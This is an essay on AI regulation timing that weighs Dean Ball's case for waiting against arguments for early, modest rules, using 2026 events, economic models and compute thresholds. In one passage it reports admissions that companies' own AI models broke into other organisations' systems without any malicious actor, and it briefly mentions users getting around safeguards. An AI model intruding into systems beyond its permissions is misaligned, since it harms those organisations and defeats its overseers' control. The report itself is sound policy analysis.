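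Defenders got to some of these flaws first. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a coalition that spent two months dealing with critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and prepared protections before announcing them. The security company Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of the flaws. But the same month, a hacker used AI agents to break into more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Hackers were also suspected of stealing billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, but Lambert considers the cryptocurrency industry a poor guide to new dangers because it has such a long history of thefts. So the capability clearly jumped, but it is still uncertain whether it is catastrophic.

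Ball was right that the leading models would not start out with open weights. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg expected Meta's open-weight Llama models to lead the field by the end of 2025, but closed models stayed ahead, and in 2026 Meta withheld the weights of its new model. Ball also doubted that a group without a state's resources could train a catastrophic model, and there is no public sign that one has.

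Companies have controlled their closed models less well than he expected. He argued that misuse leaves patterns of activity that a company can detect and stop. Anthropic detected the cyber campaigns it later described, but only after several attackers had stolen data. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that Anthropic also accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. Companies also failed to control some closed models when no malicious actor was involved. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems.

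Ball's clearest mistake concerned the developers of open-weight models. He thought companies such as Meta and Mistral, with investors and the public watching, would have to be fanatics to publish a model once it was clear from a closed one how dangerous such a model could be. But Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Ball's reasoning fits Meta's caution in 2026, but one company anywhere in the world is enough to make such a model openly available. He also doubted that the Chinese government would want a catastrophic model to exist, since it would threaten China as well, but Z.ai was able to release GLM-5.3, whatever Beijing thought of it.

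His forecast about governments was much better. He predicted that the federal government would "lash out aggressively" once it felt threatened, as it had in the pandemic, when it took control of much of daily life within weeks. He thought the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, would let it seize a laboratory's chips and office furniture. According to MTS Live's *6/25*, he warned again in May 2026 that the state would take unprecedented control once it understood the new models.

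The Trump administration reversed its position quickly. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that President Trump effectively ended safety-testing requirements soon after taking office in 2025. After Mythos Preview, his administration opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to the model from about 50 companies to 120, and in June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

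But Ball had also expected waiting to lead to better rules, and in June it led to worse ones. In *Leviathan Waking* (2026), he compared the United States to a country with no drug regulator that suddenly bans a valuable medicine because a few patients were hospitalized. Ten days later, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the essay, Ball thought officials had no plan largely because they had kept insisting that AI would never pose catastrophic risks. Officials who wait for proof before regulating may also delay their preparations.

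The federal approach was still voluntary in October, six months after Mythos Preview, when the White House and several leading companies issued a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left important questions open. Neither the withdrawal in June nor the commitment in October kept anyone from downloading GLM-5.3. The government couldn't reach that model's developer, so the capability spread despite the government's sharp reaction to the companies it could reach.

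### How Ball's position has changed

Ball has moved some way towards supporting early rules. In 2025 he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he supported SB 53, the milder successor to SB 1047, which he had opposed. About a month after legislators last amended SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Ball concluded from this that superhuman programming and mathematics were near, which made the risks seem closer and less speculative.

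Ball still thinks democratic governments should mostly react to events, and that they can take small steps now but not ambitious ones. One of his examples is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring new skills after training. If developers achieve this by letting a model read far more text at once, the rules may need little change. If the model instead updates its own weights while it works, the risks are quite different. Ball does not want legislators to commit themselves before they know which method developers will use.

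He also told the podcast that California had lost little by waiting a year, because no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. That is a fair point about 2024 and 2025, but it applies less to waiting after April 2026, when models were much better at attacking software.

By June 2026 Ball wanted the government to build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, with private auditors checking the laboratories under government supervision. He praised a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, for proposing something very similar. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the bill's auditors would assess whether a company's precautions are adequate, not only whether it follows its own safety plan. The draft did not yet require companies to follow the auditors' advice. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, as The Cognitive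 Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports, so he now works for a company that such a law would cover.

In *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that OpenAI published in November 2026, he expects one urgent problem to follow another, and much of AI policy to be made during them. This fits poorly with his 2024 argument that waiting gives legislators the chance to write a careful bill. If emergencies overlap, legislators may never get a calm period after the evidence arrives.

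### Rules aimed at the wrong target

Legislators can be right about a danger and still write rules for a kind of AI that is soon outdated. Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that this happened repeatedly to the EU AI Act.

Early drafts of the EU's AI Act dealt mainly with finished systems and their uses. When general-purpose models became central to the field, lawmakers added last-minute duties for them, including thresholds based on training compute. Developers then found that a model performs better if it uses more computation on each answer, which a training threshold does not measure. They also began to release improvements continually, which fits badly with duties that a company must meet before release. The EU then had to adjust the rules again through a code of practice. Leicht thinks SB 1047 would have had similar trouble classifying the leading models of 2025.

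Ball doubts that legislators can see such changes coming. They can learn little from a large purchase of chips, because the same chips can serve almost any kind of AI, and some new methods become public only when a product already uses them. Effects on jobs, growth and safety are easier to observe, but they may appear only after a sudden advance has caused harm. Ball's evidence of danger could arrive just as late, which also weakens the case for waiting.

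In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) thinks that general oversight of AI systems is the wrong target because the danger lies in particular capabilities and in who can use them. He would have companies look for suspicious use and perhaps verify the identity of customers who want the most sensitive capabilities, as banks do. He fears that giving oversight to a few licensed auditors would slow the spread of defensive AI. Developers would also pay the auditors, creating the same kind of conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies have.

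Checking customers works while a company runs the model on its own servers, but nobody checks who uses downloaded weights. A law based on access alone would therefore miss models like GLM-5.3.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers rather than particular models or uses, so that a company remains covered when it changes how it trains or releases its models. Legislators would still have to decide what to require of the company, and a required test can go out of date. Duties to report serious incidents or protect whistleblowers depend less on the technology. Leicht agrees that transparency rules make sense whatever form AI takes, although he considers them far too small for the problem. He believes that nobody knew enough in 2025 to write comprehensive regulation, but he opposed a ban on state AI laws because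 governments might need to act quickly.

### What a premature rule costs

A failed or unpopular rule can make the next one harder to pass. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), Leicht describes three ways this happens.

Advocates of strict rules need vivid warnings to win support, and they lose credibility if the danger does not appear when they predicted. Leicht thinks this happened with biological weapons, where some officials came to see the risk as more urgent than the evidence justified, then trusted the advocates less when early studies found little uplift. Regulation against future harm also imposes burdens immediately, while its benefits come later and are hard to see. Opponents who organise against one bill are also better prepared to fight the next. Leicht expected the critics of SB 1047 to regroup "at a moment's notice" when another safety bill appeared.

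That last prediction proved too pessimistic for California. Ball noted that SB 53 was far less controversial than SB 1047, though it dealt with the same risks and had the same sponsor. This may be because SB 53 required less. If so, a modest rule avoids much of the downside Leicht describes. The failed bill may also have made SB 53 less controversial, since Ball says the two sides came to understand each other better.

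Leicht wanted governments to spend the early years building expert institutions, such as the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, and to regulate once the risks were more tangible. This is good advice, but an institution without secure legal backing may be unable to work when the government needs it. Ball said that CAISI, the successor to the American institute, was under a stop-work order for most of the dispute over Fable 5. Leicht also acknowledged that his case for waiting weakens if capabilities jump without warning, and cyber capabilities jumped in April 2026.

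Rules that delay releases are expensive for companies. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up and prices fall. If that period lasts four to ten months, about as long as open-weight models take to catch up, a 30-day wait uses up between a tenth and a quarter of it. This cost is a strong argument against a waiting period for harmless models, but it has little bearing on duties that a company can meet without postponing a release.

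The same burdens would be harder on small developers, because they have fewer lawyers and less revenue. Legislators can largely solve this problem by exempting them from the heaviest duties, as the three state laws do.

An exemption protects open research less, because much of it depends on weights that large companies publish. If a rule makes those companies reluctant to publish, university laboratories and small firms lose the models they build on, even though they are exempt. Ball told 80,000 Hours that he entered AI policy partly to defend open models, which he sees as protection against a few companies becoming too powerful. He admits that open models might turn out to be a bad idea, but he worries that early regulation could set AI on a course that is hard to reverse.

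Open models may also help defenders. Lambert thinks they provide balance between attackers and defenders. Mowshowitz replies that equal access is not enough. Far more skilled people used to work in defence than in crime, but AI lets criminals with money do without skilled people, so he argues that defenders need a better model, and need it first. This is a reason to delay some releases of weights, but not to burden open research in general. A law that requires a safety plan and a test before publication leaves the developer free to publish.

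Ball also worries that interest groups would take over a regulator created to prevent catastrophes. Teachers' unions, actors or therapists might use it to protect their jobs from AI, which would distract it from that purpose. This risk grows with the regulator's powers. Such groups would gain little from controlling an office that can only receive incident reports and fine companies for not filing them, but much more from controlling one that can refuse licences.

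### Speculative harms and foreign attackers

Ball argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would set a bad precedent, because if lawmakers could regulate one emerging technology over almost entirely speculative risks, they could do the same to every other promising technology of the coming decade. He later added that anyone recommending a policy for millions of people should be much surer of the future than someone making a private investment, and that 60 or 70 per cent confidence would not be enough.

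Ball himself supplied the best counterexample. No quantum computer can yet break the encryption that protects the internet, but mathematicians have good reason to believe a powerful enough one could. The US government has therefore set standards for encryption that would withstand such a computer, and Apple has built this kind of encryption into its messaging service. Ball approves because the threat is well defined and the remedy is known. He also wants governments to strengthen biosecurity and cybersecurity in advance, although those threats are less well defined. His objection therefore applies to vague rules against vague dangers, and by late 2026 the danger of AI being used to break into computers was no longer vague.

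Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, also pointed out to Ball a weakness in the demand for high confidence. A doctor who would choose one treatment for themselves but recommend a more easily defended one to a patient may not be doing the patient a favour. Doing nothing is also a policy that affects millions of people. A legislature that is 60 per cent sure of a serious danger should at least compare the harm from a mistaken rule with the harm from a mistaken delay. Ball answers that people trust their own intuitions about the future too much, so acting on them would do more harm than good on average. This is a good reason to be cautious about measures that are hard to undo.

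Finally, Ball pointed out that American law has little power over the most determined attackers, such as Hamas or the Iranian government, who would not care about a lawsuit from California's attorney general. But laws on frontier models mostly bind the developers whose models such attackers might use. A terrorist group that ignores American law still can't use a model that its developer has guarded well and kept off the open market. Ball accepts a version of this argument. On 80,000 Hours, he mocked the idea that it is enough to hold the terrorist liable for a pandemic, and said that AI companies have some responsibility to reduce well-known risks.

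The objection is stronger when the developer is foreign. Neither California nor Congress could have made Z.ai postpone GLM-5.3, and an American rule that slows only American open-weight models may send users to Chinese ones. Domestic law can still protect the closed models that foreign developers copy. It can also give American defenders earlier warning of what foreign models will soon be able to do, because the same abilities have usually appeared in American models first.

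## The argument for modest rules before the danger is shown

People who want modest rules now mostly want early warning. Requiring large developers to test models, publish safety plans or report incidents places little burden on them. If a government starts asking for this information only after an attack, it has to learn how to collect, read and act on it during an emergency.

### Three problems with acting late

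Anderljung and colleagues gave an early version of the argument in 2023. They thought frontier models needed their own rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is deployed, and models spread.

A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, but its success at a particular task can stay near zero and then rise suddenly. Researchers have reported such jumps in arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, though others have disputed them. Abilities also grow after release, when customers train a model further on their own data, connect it to tools such as a search engine, or find better ways to phrase requests. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user found a string of letters that made it malfunction. A developer can therefore test a model carefully before launch and still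 miss something important.

Misuse is hard to prevent because the same ability can have harmless and harmful uses. A model that writes persuasive text can help a company write internal messages or a propagandist write disinformation, and the developer can't tell from the model alone how people will use it. Safeguards help, but determined users sometimes get around them.

In Anderljung and colleagues' examples, the speed at which AI capabilities spread ranges from immediate to slow. Nvidia published StyleGAN, a model that generates realistic faces, in February 2019, and fake social media accounts were using its pictures later that year. Outsiders took two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes. In general, competitors matched or improved on a new result within one to two years. Open-weight models now usually catch up with the leading models in four to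 ten months, so governments have less time than Anderljung and colleagues assumed.

The three problems make one another worse. If someone discovers a dangerous ability in a model after its developer has published the weights, it is too late to keep the model private. Rules for particular industries, such as banking and health care, don't solve this because criminals ignore them. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted duties at every stage, from development to after release.

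Later events fit this account fairly well. Z.ai said the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.3 developed faster than it expected, and a later version of Claude Mythos Preview did better than the first on simulated attacks without a new release. But the argument shows only that danger could arrive with little notice, not how likely that is. It is therefore not enough by itself to answer Ball's point that waiting is a mistake only if several things go wrong together.

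### Anthropic's eighteen months

In October 2024, a month after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months. It argued that time to prevent the risks was running out.

Anthropic based the warning on how fast test scores were rising. In October 2023 its Claude 2 solved about 2 per cent of a set of real programming problems. A year later Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49 per cent. On a hard science test, the best score rose from 39 to 77 per cent in ten months, while human experts scored 81 per cent. The company acknowledged that models still gave little extra help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. But in 2023 it had predicted real risks from cyber or weapons misuse within two to three years, and it now thought those risks were much closer.

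The eighteen months ended in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the forecast was close for cyber attacks. It is harder to judge for biology, where the largest laboratory trial had found that mid-2025 models gave novices only modest help. Anthropic was also partly forecasting its own behaviour, since it built the model that confirmed the forecast.

Governments had done little by then, and only California had a frontier AI law it could enforce. Two weeks after the announcement, Winter and Bullock (2026) judged in their essay *Radical Optionality* that a company could probably have legally released a model like Mythos Preview to everyone without warning.

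April turned out not to be a final deadline. Illinois passed its law that summer, and no publicly known catastrophe followed. But Anthropic had also predicted that governments that delayed would adopt hasty, badly designed rules that failed to prevent the risks. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 came close to fitting that description. It made Anthropic withdraw two models while weaker open-weight ones kept spreading.

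### How much time waiting needs

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The comparison is only worrying if AI moves faster than governments by enough to matter, and that can be put as a condition. Waiting works only if

A ≥ R

where A is the time from a clear warning to wide availability of the dangerous capability, and R is the time needed to make a rule and apply it.

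If the warning comes on the day a closed model with the capability appears, A equals the lag. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put that lag at 4 to 7 months for cyber capabilities. The table subtracts R from A for a statute that takes two years and for an executive order that takes three weeks. The last row adds the 60 days the White House gave agencies in June 2026 to design their framework.

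| Measure | R | Time to spare with a 4-month lag | Time to spare with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 24 months | 20 months too late | 17 months too late |
| Executive order that applies at once | 0.7 months | 3.3 months | 6.3 months |
| Executive order plus 60 days of preparation | 2.7 months | 1.3 months | 4.3 months |

A legislature that needs two years to put a law into effect has to start 17 to 20 months before the capability appears anywhere. Anthropic's warning came about that early. If a legislature had started in October 2024 and taken two years, its law would have taken effect in October 2026, six months after Mythos Preview and two months after anyone could download GLM-5.3. California's law took effect three months before Mythos Preview because the state moved faster and required less.

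Waiting to regulate is risky even if a president can respond quickly by executive order, because an order can only use powers that Congress has already granted. The order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme, and the compulsory action that followed relied on export controls of doubtful legality. Orders are also easy to undo. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers to report on their most advanced models, and the government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

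Warnings are also rarely clear on the first day. If experts spend four months arguing about whether a model is dangerous, A shrinks to between zero and three months. The executive order, which takes 60 days to prepare, would then come too late if the lag is the shorter one and only just in time if it is the longer one.

A government that fails the condition may still have been right to wait, because the danger may never arrive or the rule may be useless against it. But the condition implies that someone who favours waiting has to believe that the warning will come early or that the government will already be able to act quickly.

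### Options that waiting keeps and options it loses

Option value is economists' term for the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information. It is usually an argument for waiting, because a legislature that holds off can choose a better rule once it knows more, whereas a law is hard to change once passed.

Winter and Bullock accept much of this. They point to the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that almost immediately became mostly obsolete because of the personal computer. They also think excessive regulation of nuclear power caused many deaths by prolonging the use of dirtier fuels. For now, they oppose licensing AI developers.

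A government can also lose options by waiting. Hiring experts, building secure channels for sensitive information and drafting flexible legal powers take years. Officials who begin only when the danger is obvious may have to choose between doing nothing and taking crude measures. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to avoid burdensome rules but spend heavily on the ability to write and enforce them. They would start with reporting duties, published safety plans, whistleblower protection, government testing, better security for model weights and more technical staff.

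Most of this would require little of developers. Winter and Bullock estimate that under the abandoned Biden rule, about five companies would each have had to email the government every few months. Taxpayers would pay most of the cost, but so far they have paid little. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little.

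These measures help a government meet the timing condition. Reports from inside a company give earlier warning, trained staff and prepared rules shorten R, and better security can delay the spread. If a developer told the government about a dangerous capability two months before releasing the model, A would rise from 4–7 months to 6–9. That would be just enough time for a rule that takes six months, about as long as the main duties of California's law took.

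Ball and Ramakrishnan reach a similar conclusion, although Ball is much more doubtful about early regulation in general. They think frontier AI rules should, at least for now, mainly aim to reduce uncertainty about the risks. They suggest that the rules might require large developers to disclose regularly whether they have found major new capabilities in any of their models, and how they looked for them.

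Another argument for modest early rules is that waiting until someone shows that a model is dangerous would give developers a reason not to investigate, because finding a danger would bring the rules into force. Governments depend heavily on developers for evidence, so waiting for proof can make it less likely to appear.

Whistleblowers can disclose some of what companies leave out. California's new law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. An engineer in another department who noticed a danger would have to rely on the state's general protections, which cover reports of lawbreaking. Winter and Bullock support a bipartisan federal bill that would also protect people who report a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law.

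Their case for spending is less careful than their case for reporting. They think AI could change the world so much that even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted would be worth paying for. That reasoning would justify almost any programme, so it can't help a government choose between them, which it has to do because skilled people and political attention are scarce even when money is not.

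Winter and Bullock also discuss the fear that an agency with more experts and more information might start looking for reasons to intervene, and do so too soon. They reply that their proposals give the agency little power to coerce, and that elected politicians should supervise it. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use those against its opponents.

Under that restraint, an agency could receive a clear warning and have no lawful way to act on it. Officials may then stretch a law written for something else, as they did in June 2026. An emergency statute with the limits Conner suggests would let the agency act, but it would also carry some of the risk that Winter and Bullock want to avoid.

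### What economists' models assume about learning

Formal models make the disagreement about waiting more precise, mainly by stating how people learn that a technology is dangerous.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have harmful uses, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. As long as nothing goes wrong, people become more confident that nothing will. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the rate at which it would show itself, then

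dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

If λ is 0.5 a year, two quiet years lower the probability of danger from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. The best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up once the danger looks unlikely.

Faster growth in a technology's capabilities can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Its potential damage grows with its capabilities, while its long-run benefits are so large that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Without regulation, companies may adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that temporarily banning its use in the most dangerous industries could help.

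Their case for delay assumes that evidence arrives with time, even if few people use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harms only through use, so waiting without using the technology would reveal nothing about them.

Gans's model has two periods. Using AI brings a benefit b in each period, and if AI is harmful it also causes damage d, which is larger than b. The probability of harm is μ, and δ is the weight given to the second period. If people can stop using AI after discovering harm, full adoption in the first period is worth

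b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the immediate benefit and the expected damage. The last is the benefit of continuing to use AI if it proves harmless. Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9. Without the second period, adoption would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm were below 25 per cent. The chance to learn raises that limit to about 39 per cent, so it can be worth accepting an expected loss now to find out whether AI is harmful.

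The result changes if people can't stop.

| Probability that AI is harmful | Best first step if people can stop later | Best first step if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Full adoption | Full adoption |
| 20 per cent | Full adoption | About two-thirds |
| 35 per cent | Full adoption | None |
| 70 per cent | None | None |

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights once it has published them. A government that is unsure about a new model could therefore reasonably allow the company to sell it as a service and still object to the release of its weights.

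Learning through use is also less attractive when the possible harm is catastrophic. If d is 100 instead of 4, adoption is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is below 2 per cent, even if people can stop later. Gans is mainly concerned with less extreme harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity.

Neither model includes an attacker who chooses when to strike. A terrorist group preparing an attack produces no evidence of harm until it acts, so a year without harm is weaker evidence of safety than in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Developers also keep replacing their AI systems, so two years without harm from the systems of 2024 are little evidence of the safety of those of 2026.

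Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, claim that the harm from delay often multiplies over time, while the burden of acting early often grows only by addition. They use pandemics as an example. If cases double every week, a lockdown that starts three weeks late begins with eight times as many infections, whereas starting three weeks early adds three weeks of lockdown. They conclude that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence, for instance by tightening safety standards when a test's first results look dangerous.

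This is an analogy, not a formal model, and Kolt and colleagues apply it only to harms that spread quickly through connected systems. It fits an engineered virus or an attack that jumps between computer networks better than it fits data theft, since each theft takes some effort and doesn't cause the next. The losses from early rules can also multiply, because a rule that keeps a promising company from starting also prevents everything that company would have built.

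### What models of an AI race add

Competition affects whether developers will take precautions without a law. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models companies racing to be first with a powerful AI system. A company that skips safety work moves s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains.

When the prize is large and close, the companies as a group do better with safe development if

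p > 1 − 1/s

but competition makes them choose it only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, regulation helps because everyone would gain from safety work but each company is tempted to skip it. Below 33 per cent, rules hold back useful risk-taking, and above 78 per cent companies are careful anyway. With more than two competitors, regulation helps over a wider range.

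When a decisive breakthrough is far off, companies mostly choose safety without being told to. Under some conditions, society would then gain from encouraging them to take more risk. So the case for rules is stronger when companies believe they are close to a breakthrough.

Han and colleagues use "early" to describe a race whose prize is near, not rules that begin early, so their results don't establish when regulation should start. Their main model also has no malicious users. In it, the careless company suffers the setback, whereas misuse mostly hurts other people. Counting those victims would make safe development worthwhile for society at a lower risk than 33 per cent, but a company would have even less reason to choose it voluntarily.

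### Amodei's outline and the charge of capture

By November 2026, Dario Amodei, the most prominent supporter of early rules, was asking for more than modest ones. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that month, proposes a federal law for frontier developers. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

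Risk assessments and testing are modest rules, but a power to block training is much closer to a licence. The wait mainly concerns how quickly AI speeds up its own development, which affects misuse only indirectly. Someone who accepts the argument for early information can therefore still reject the power to block training and the wait, which make up half of the outline.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals got a cool reception outside Anthropic. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control, usually at the expense of their smaller competitors.

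In September, Sacks asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He also said that developers are responsible for safety and that fear of AI was becoming "a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In October he criticized a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*).

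Companies can slow down on their own. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but that delay does not bind its competitors. Voluntary caution may also fall short because, in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a company that bears only part of the damage has too little reason to avoid it.

Sacks's complaint about the draft bill is stronger. According to 24/7 Wall St., the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a frontier model, a fiftieth of the compute used for Grok 4. A well-funded start-up can afford such a run, which costs roughly $10 million to $20 million. Fixed costs hurt small companies most. If compliance cost $2 million a year, it would take 0.4 per cent of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 20 per cent at one earning $10 million. The $500 million revenue threshold in the three state laws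 avoids most of this problem.

Some supporters of regulation also worry about capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks President Trump is foolish to say no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

As with the interest groups that worry Ball, the risk of capture depends on the regulator's powers. If the regulator could block training, a company with friends in government might get approval while its competitor waits. Capture is therefore a good reason to be careful with the strict parts of Amodei's outline, but a weak reason to reject the modest ones.

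### Whether modest rules would stop an attacker

Modest rules would rarely stop an attacker directly. Publishing a safety plan does not remove anyone's access to a model, and incident reports are written only after something has gone wrong. California's law was already in force when a lone activist used stolen Anthropic credentials to attack political parties in the spring of 2026.

The main exception is a law that holds a company to its own plan. Without one, a developer under commercial pressure might monitor its customers less or protect its model weights less, and either would make misuse easier. Whether such a law works depends on the regulator's skill. In the model of AI regulation by Bova and colleagues, companies see how good a regulator is at detecting unsafe work before they decide how careful to be. If the regulator detects little, companies can act as if there were no regulator.

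Bova and colleagues also found that a government discourages private regulators from improving if it pays them only for the violations they catch. When a regulator is good at its job, companies become careful, and the regulator earns nothing. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when a regulator misses something it should have caught. Illinois, which will require yearly independent audits, faces a version of this problem.

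Modest rules mainly supply information, and its value depends on what people do with it. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of an attack causing $500 million in damage, and that better information prevents one such attack in ten. The expected saving is $2.5 million, which might not cover the cost of the rules. If the attack were instead an engineered pandemic causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected saving would be $5 billion. The case for modest rules is therefore much stronger for rare catastrophes than for ordinary cybercrime.

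Early information is most useful for defences that take years to build, such as DNA screening.

The information would also have gaps. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that rules for the largest developers may miss dangerous models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to this. If such models became common, Ball and Ramakrishnan would want massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They think restrictions on who may possess a model could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

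### Whether modest rules grow stricter

Opponents also fear that a modest rule is only the first step, and some supporters do intend to go further. Winter and Bullock describe independent audits as the next step after reporting and transparency, and Illinois added audits within a year of California's law.

But politicians have also weakened or delayed rules, including New York's bill and the European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems. These laws are too new to show a long-term trend, and so far there has been pressure both to strengthen and to weaken them.

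The strictest American action, the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026, did not grow out of a modest federal rule, because none existed. The government went from a voluntary framework to a compulsory withdrawal in ten days, and it might have done less if it had had better information beforehand.

Even the expectation of stricter rules can discourage innovation. Gans cites research that found a 35 per cent fall in medical implant patenting after an extension of product liability became possible. AI developers might react in the same way if they saw every reporting duty as a step towards licensing. Legislators can reduce that fear by writing limits on the agency's powers into the law, for example by requiring a new vote before an agency that collects reports may block a release.

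## What should switch the rules on

A legislature that can't predict when a dangerous model will arrive can pass a law now and specify what will trigger its rules, such as an amount of training compute or a score on a test. A useful trigger comes early enough for people to take precautions, relies on a measurement that outsiders can trust, and is hard for a developer to avoid. Every trigger in use or under discussion falls short on at least one of these criteria.

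### Training compute

The EU and California both use training compute to decide when certain rules apply. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the weights secure. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who releases a model above it must publish a report on that model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it.

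One advantage of a compute threshold is that developers know before training whether a model will cross it. The EU can therefore demand notice as soon as a company knows this, before there is a model to test. Large runs are also hard to hide, because they occupy thousands of chips for months. Finally, the threshold spares small developers. At $2 an hour per chip, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $185 million, which few university laboratories or young companies can afford, though a well-funded start-up could pay for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

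The exact number is harder to defend. SB 1047 also used 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models of that size especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The bill's supporters mostly treated the number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

### How falling costs undermine a fixed line

Epoch AI publishes a table of models' training compute and their scores on its capability index. All the compute figures below are estimates, and Epoch AI gives each a confidence label.

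| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Score | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 122–126 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146 | No | No |
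| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148 | No | No |

Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 used little more than a quarter of GPT-4's compute but scored at least 22 points higher. Its score is so close to GPT-5's that the margins of error overlap. Yet both OpenAI models are above the EU's compute threshold, and Kimi K2.5 is below it. Grok 4 used more than 80 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored roughly the same.

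This erosion happens because training a model to a given capability takes less compute each year. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP will take less than 10^25 after about 1.3 years (ln 10 / ln 6). Lowering California's threshold from 10^26 to the EU's 10^25 would therefore keep the law up to date for only about 15 months longer.

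Anthropic wants a lower compute threshold. On 4 December 2026, one of its co-founders, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53. He said it had urged 10^25 for large developers since June, even though he expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because the company believes its training is more efficient.

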